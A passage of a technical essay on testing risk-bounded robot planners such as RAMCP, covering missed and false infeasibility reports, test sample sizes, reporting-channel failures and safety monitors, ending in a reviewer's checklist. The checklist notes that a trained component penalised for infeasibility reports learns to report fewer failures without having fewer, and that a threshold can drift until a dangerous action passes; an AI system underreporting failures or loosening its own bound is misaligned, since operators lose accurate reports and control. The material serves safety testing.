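In an infeasible case, max(ρ\*, α) equals ρ\*, so the excess is the risk above the minimum achievable, ρ\*. In a feasible case, the excess is the risk above the bound, α, because the operator allows the planner any risk up to α.

The table shows these measures for a hypothetical planner that works like RAMCP and sends a report whenever it falls back. The example assumes that searches later in the trip run to completion, and it uses exact risks in place of observed failure rates. Excess risk and gap are in percentage points.

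| Bound | First search | Robot's policy | Risk | Excess risk | Report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Complete | Creep, then park if in G | 8% | 0 | Correct, gives 8% | 0 |
| 5% | Stopped at U = 20% | Creep, then park if in G | 8% | 0 | Correct, gives 20% | +12 |
| 5% | Stopped at U = 12% | Direct road | 12% | 4 | Correct, gives 12% | 0 |
| 5% | No successful run found | Direct road | 12% | 4 | Missed | −7 |
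| 8% | Complete | Creep, then park if in G | 8% | 0 | False, gives 8% | 0 |
| 10% | Complete | Coin toss between creeping and parking, and the direct road | 10% | 0 | None needed | 0 |
| 10% | Stopped at U = 12% | Direct road | 12% | 2 | False, gives 12% | 0 |

Over the four infeasible cases, the mean excess risk is 2 points and the missed-report rate is 25%. Two of the three feasible cases produced a report, so the false-report rate is 67%.

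The fault in RAMCP's published pseudocode causes the missed report. The planner never falls back in that case, so it never sends a report triggered by the fallback.

A rounding error causes the false report under the 8% bound. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.2 × 0.4 comes out slightly above 0.08, so the planner reports that it cannot meet the bound even though the true risk is exactly 8%. Adding a tolerance to the comparison fixes this, provided the tolerance is far smaller than any risk the operator cares about.

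A single pass-or-fail score would not show whether the planner got the action or the report wrong. When the search was stopped at 12% under the 5% bound, the report was correct, but a safer action was available. Under the 8% bound, the planner chose the right action and reported it wrongly. The average gap of +0.7 points is also misleading, because it makes the planner look slightly cautious even though in one case it led the operator to expect a 5% risk when the true risk was 12%. Testers should therefore publish the worst negative gap as well as the average.

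*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) makes a similar separation for monitors that reject a model's doubtful outputs, measuring the hazard a monitor removes, the hazard that remains, and the loss of useful service. A monitor that rejects everything leaves no hazard but makes the system useless, much as a planner that always reports infeasibility never misses an infeasible case. The trade-off can be severe. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. All the monitors together correctly rejected only about half of the sources of error, with a loss of availability of about 0.3.

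Feasible and infeasible cases also need separate scores, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests of FAITH. Even a low false-report rate can produce more false reports than true ones. If 1% of situations are infeasible and the planner misses none of them, a false-report rate of 2% produces 198 false reports for every 100 true ones. About a third of reports are then true, which is roughly where sending help to the delivery robot breaks even. At a false-report rate of 5%, only about one report in six is true.

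### RAMCP's stated and observed risk

Chatterjee and colleagues lowered the bound until RAMCP found no feasible solution, making 1,000 runs at each setting. Their stated risk (the larger of the bound and U) is close to what a good report would give the operator, so comparing it with the share of failed runs is a sensible test of how accurate such a report would be.

The paper calls the stated risk a "lower bound", but its Theorem 2 makes it an upper bound on the true risk. Under the theorem, a failure rate above the stated risk points to a programming error, an inaccurate model or bad luck. If the stated risk were only a lower bound, a planner could fail far more often than stated without anything being wrong. "Lower bound" would fit the chance of success, which is at least 1 minus the stated risk, and that may be the intended meaning.

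Under the theorem's interpretation, an observed risk below the stated one is reassuring. It can happen because U was still above the minimum when the search stopped, or because the planner did not need all the risk it was allowed. Testers can tell which explanation applies by calculating the exact minimum in a small problem. An observed risk well above the stated one is dangerous. The interrupted RAO\* search described earlier would be an example, with a gap of −50 points.

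Small gaps may be due to chance. If the true risk is 10%, the failure rate over 1,000 runs will usually be within about two percentage points of that. Kurečka and colleagues added their looser statistical test for this reason.

Testers should start with a problem whose minimum achievable risk they know and keep lowering the risk bound well past that minimum. They should check that the robot keeps choosing the least risky action and that every run produces a report. Stopping when the planner first fails to find a plan would end the test just when the fallback is needed, and the failure alone would not show whether the last bound was impossible or the search was too short.

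### How many cases are enough

If a planner misses a share m of infeasible cases, the chance that it gets through n independent such cases without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 1%, testers need 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes at least 299 cases without a miss. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives the same figure, along with 29 clean trials for a rate under 10% and 2,995 for a rate under 0.1%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false positives in a small test of 20 components, and correctly concludes only that the false-positive rate is below 13.9%.

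A good planner can fail the 299-case test through bad luck. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of finishing without a miss. Testers can allow one miss if they run 473 cases, using the method in *Binomial Distribution*, which Collins (2010) wrote for the US Army Research Laboratory. But they must choose between the two tests before they start. If they run 299 cases and add another 174 only after seeing one miss, a planner with a miss rate of exactly 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of at most 5%.

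Reliability and confidence level are easy to confuse. The summary of Collins states that 29 trials without a failure show 95% reliability with 90% confidence, but that would take 45 trials. The worked example later in the same document correctly gives 90% reliability with 95% confidence for 29 trials.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Running the planner 299 times at one junction tests it only at that junction, and if the planner is deterministic, the last 298 runs add no information. Testers should vary the road, the bound and the cause of infeasibility, including bad luck, a changed environment and conflicting constraints.

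Even 299 varied cases cover only the causes someone thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper bound on the probability of meeting a kind of failure that testing has not yet produced. The calculation uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, since many such kinds suggest that there are others not yet seen. As a rough example, suppose an operator sorts 300 randomly chosen fallbacks from real trips by cause, and six causes appear once each. The chance that the next fallback has a new cause is then about 6/300, or 2%. This method works only with a random sample from real use, so testers need random cases as well as the ones they build.

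### Breaking the reporting channel

The planner's log can record every failure report as sent even when none reaches the operator. The radio may be out of range, the message may be queued behind hundreds of others, or the dispatcher's software may discard a message type it does not recognise. Testers should therefore count a report as delivered only when it appears on the operator's screen in time for the operator to act.

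If the channel loses 2% of messages at random, a 299-case test that checks the screen will almost certainly reveal the problem. Losses are harder to find when they coincide with fallbacks. A robot in an underpass may have poor sensor readings and no signal at once, so a channel that works 99.9% of the time overall could still fail during most fallbacks.

Srivastava proposes crediting a safeguard only when someone has shown that it works under realistic failure, and testing the monitors as well as the system they watch. The method has no empirical validation yet, but this part is ordinary good engineering. For the delivery robot, testers should cut the connection just before a fallback, delay a message past its 15-second deadline, crash the reporting program, and make 50 robots report at once. In every case the robot should carry out its fallback without waiting. It should store the report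 and send it, marked as late, when the connection returns.

The operator's side needs testing too, because the operator receives no failure reports whether the trip is trouble-free or the connection is dead. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that the robot sends every few seconds to confirm that it is running and within its bound. If several in a row don't arrive, the operator's screen should show an alarm. Testers can check this by switching the robot off.

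Test results also go out of date. Srivastava suggests recording what each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change invalidates only the results it affects. For example, a new radio would require new tests of the channel but not of the risk calculation, and a slower computer would require new tests of the interrupted searches.

### A reviewer's checklist

| Check | What goes wrong otherwise |
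|---|---|
| In known infeasible cases, the robot takes the least risky action even if another pays far more | A penalty that was large enough in testing is too small for a new payoff |
| If the search finds no successful run, the robot uses a prepared fallback and sends a report | The planner drops its constraint and pursues payoff, as in RAMCP's pseudocode |
| The planner reports "impossible" only when its lower estimate of the minimum risk exceeds the bound | An operator raises the bound or cancels a trip that only needed more search time |
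| The planner compares risk with the operator's original bound, which neither it nor an AI agent can change | The threshold drifts upwards until a dangerous action passes, as ConstrainedZero's can |
| After a fallback, the robot does not resume its task without permission or proof of a false alarm | It parks safely, gets its 5% allowance back and raises the risk of the whole trip to 11.2% |
| The record of the failure survives after the robot reaches safety | The next feasibility test passes and the warning disappears |
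| The fallback starts on time whether or not anyone answers | The robot waits in traffic for an operator who is busy with other robots |
| Reports reach the operator's screen in time, and silence raises an alarm | A broken connection looks like a normal trip |
| In no group of cases does the observed risk clearly exceed the stated risk | Overcautious figures in easy cases hide understated risk in dangerous ones |
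| Training never deducts points for an infeasibility report | A trained component learns to report fewer failures without having fewer |
| Developers repeat the affected tests after every change to the model, computer or messaging software | The test results describe a system that is no longer in use |
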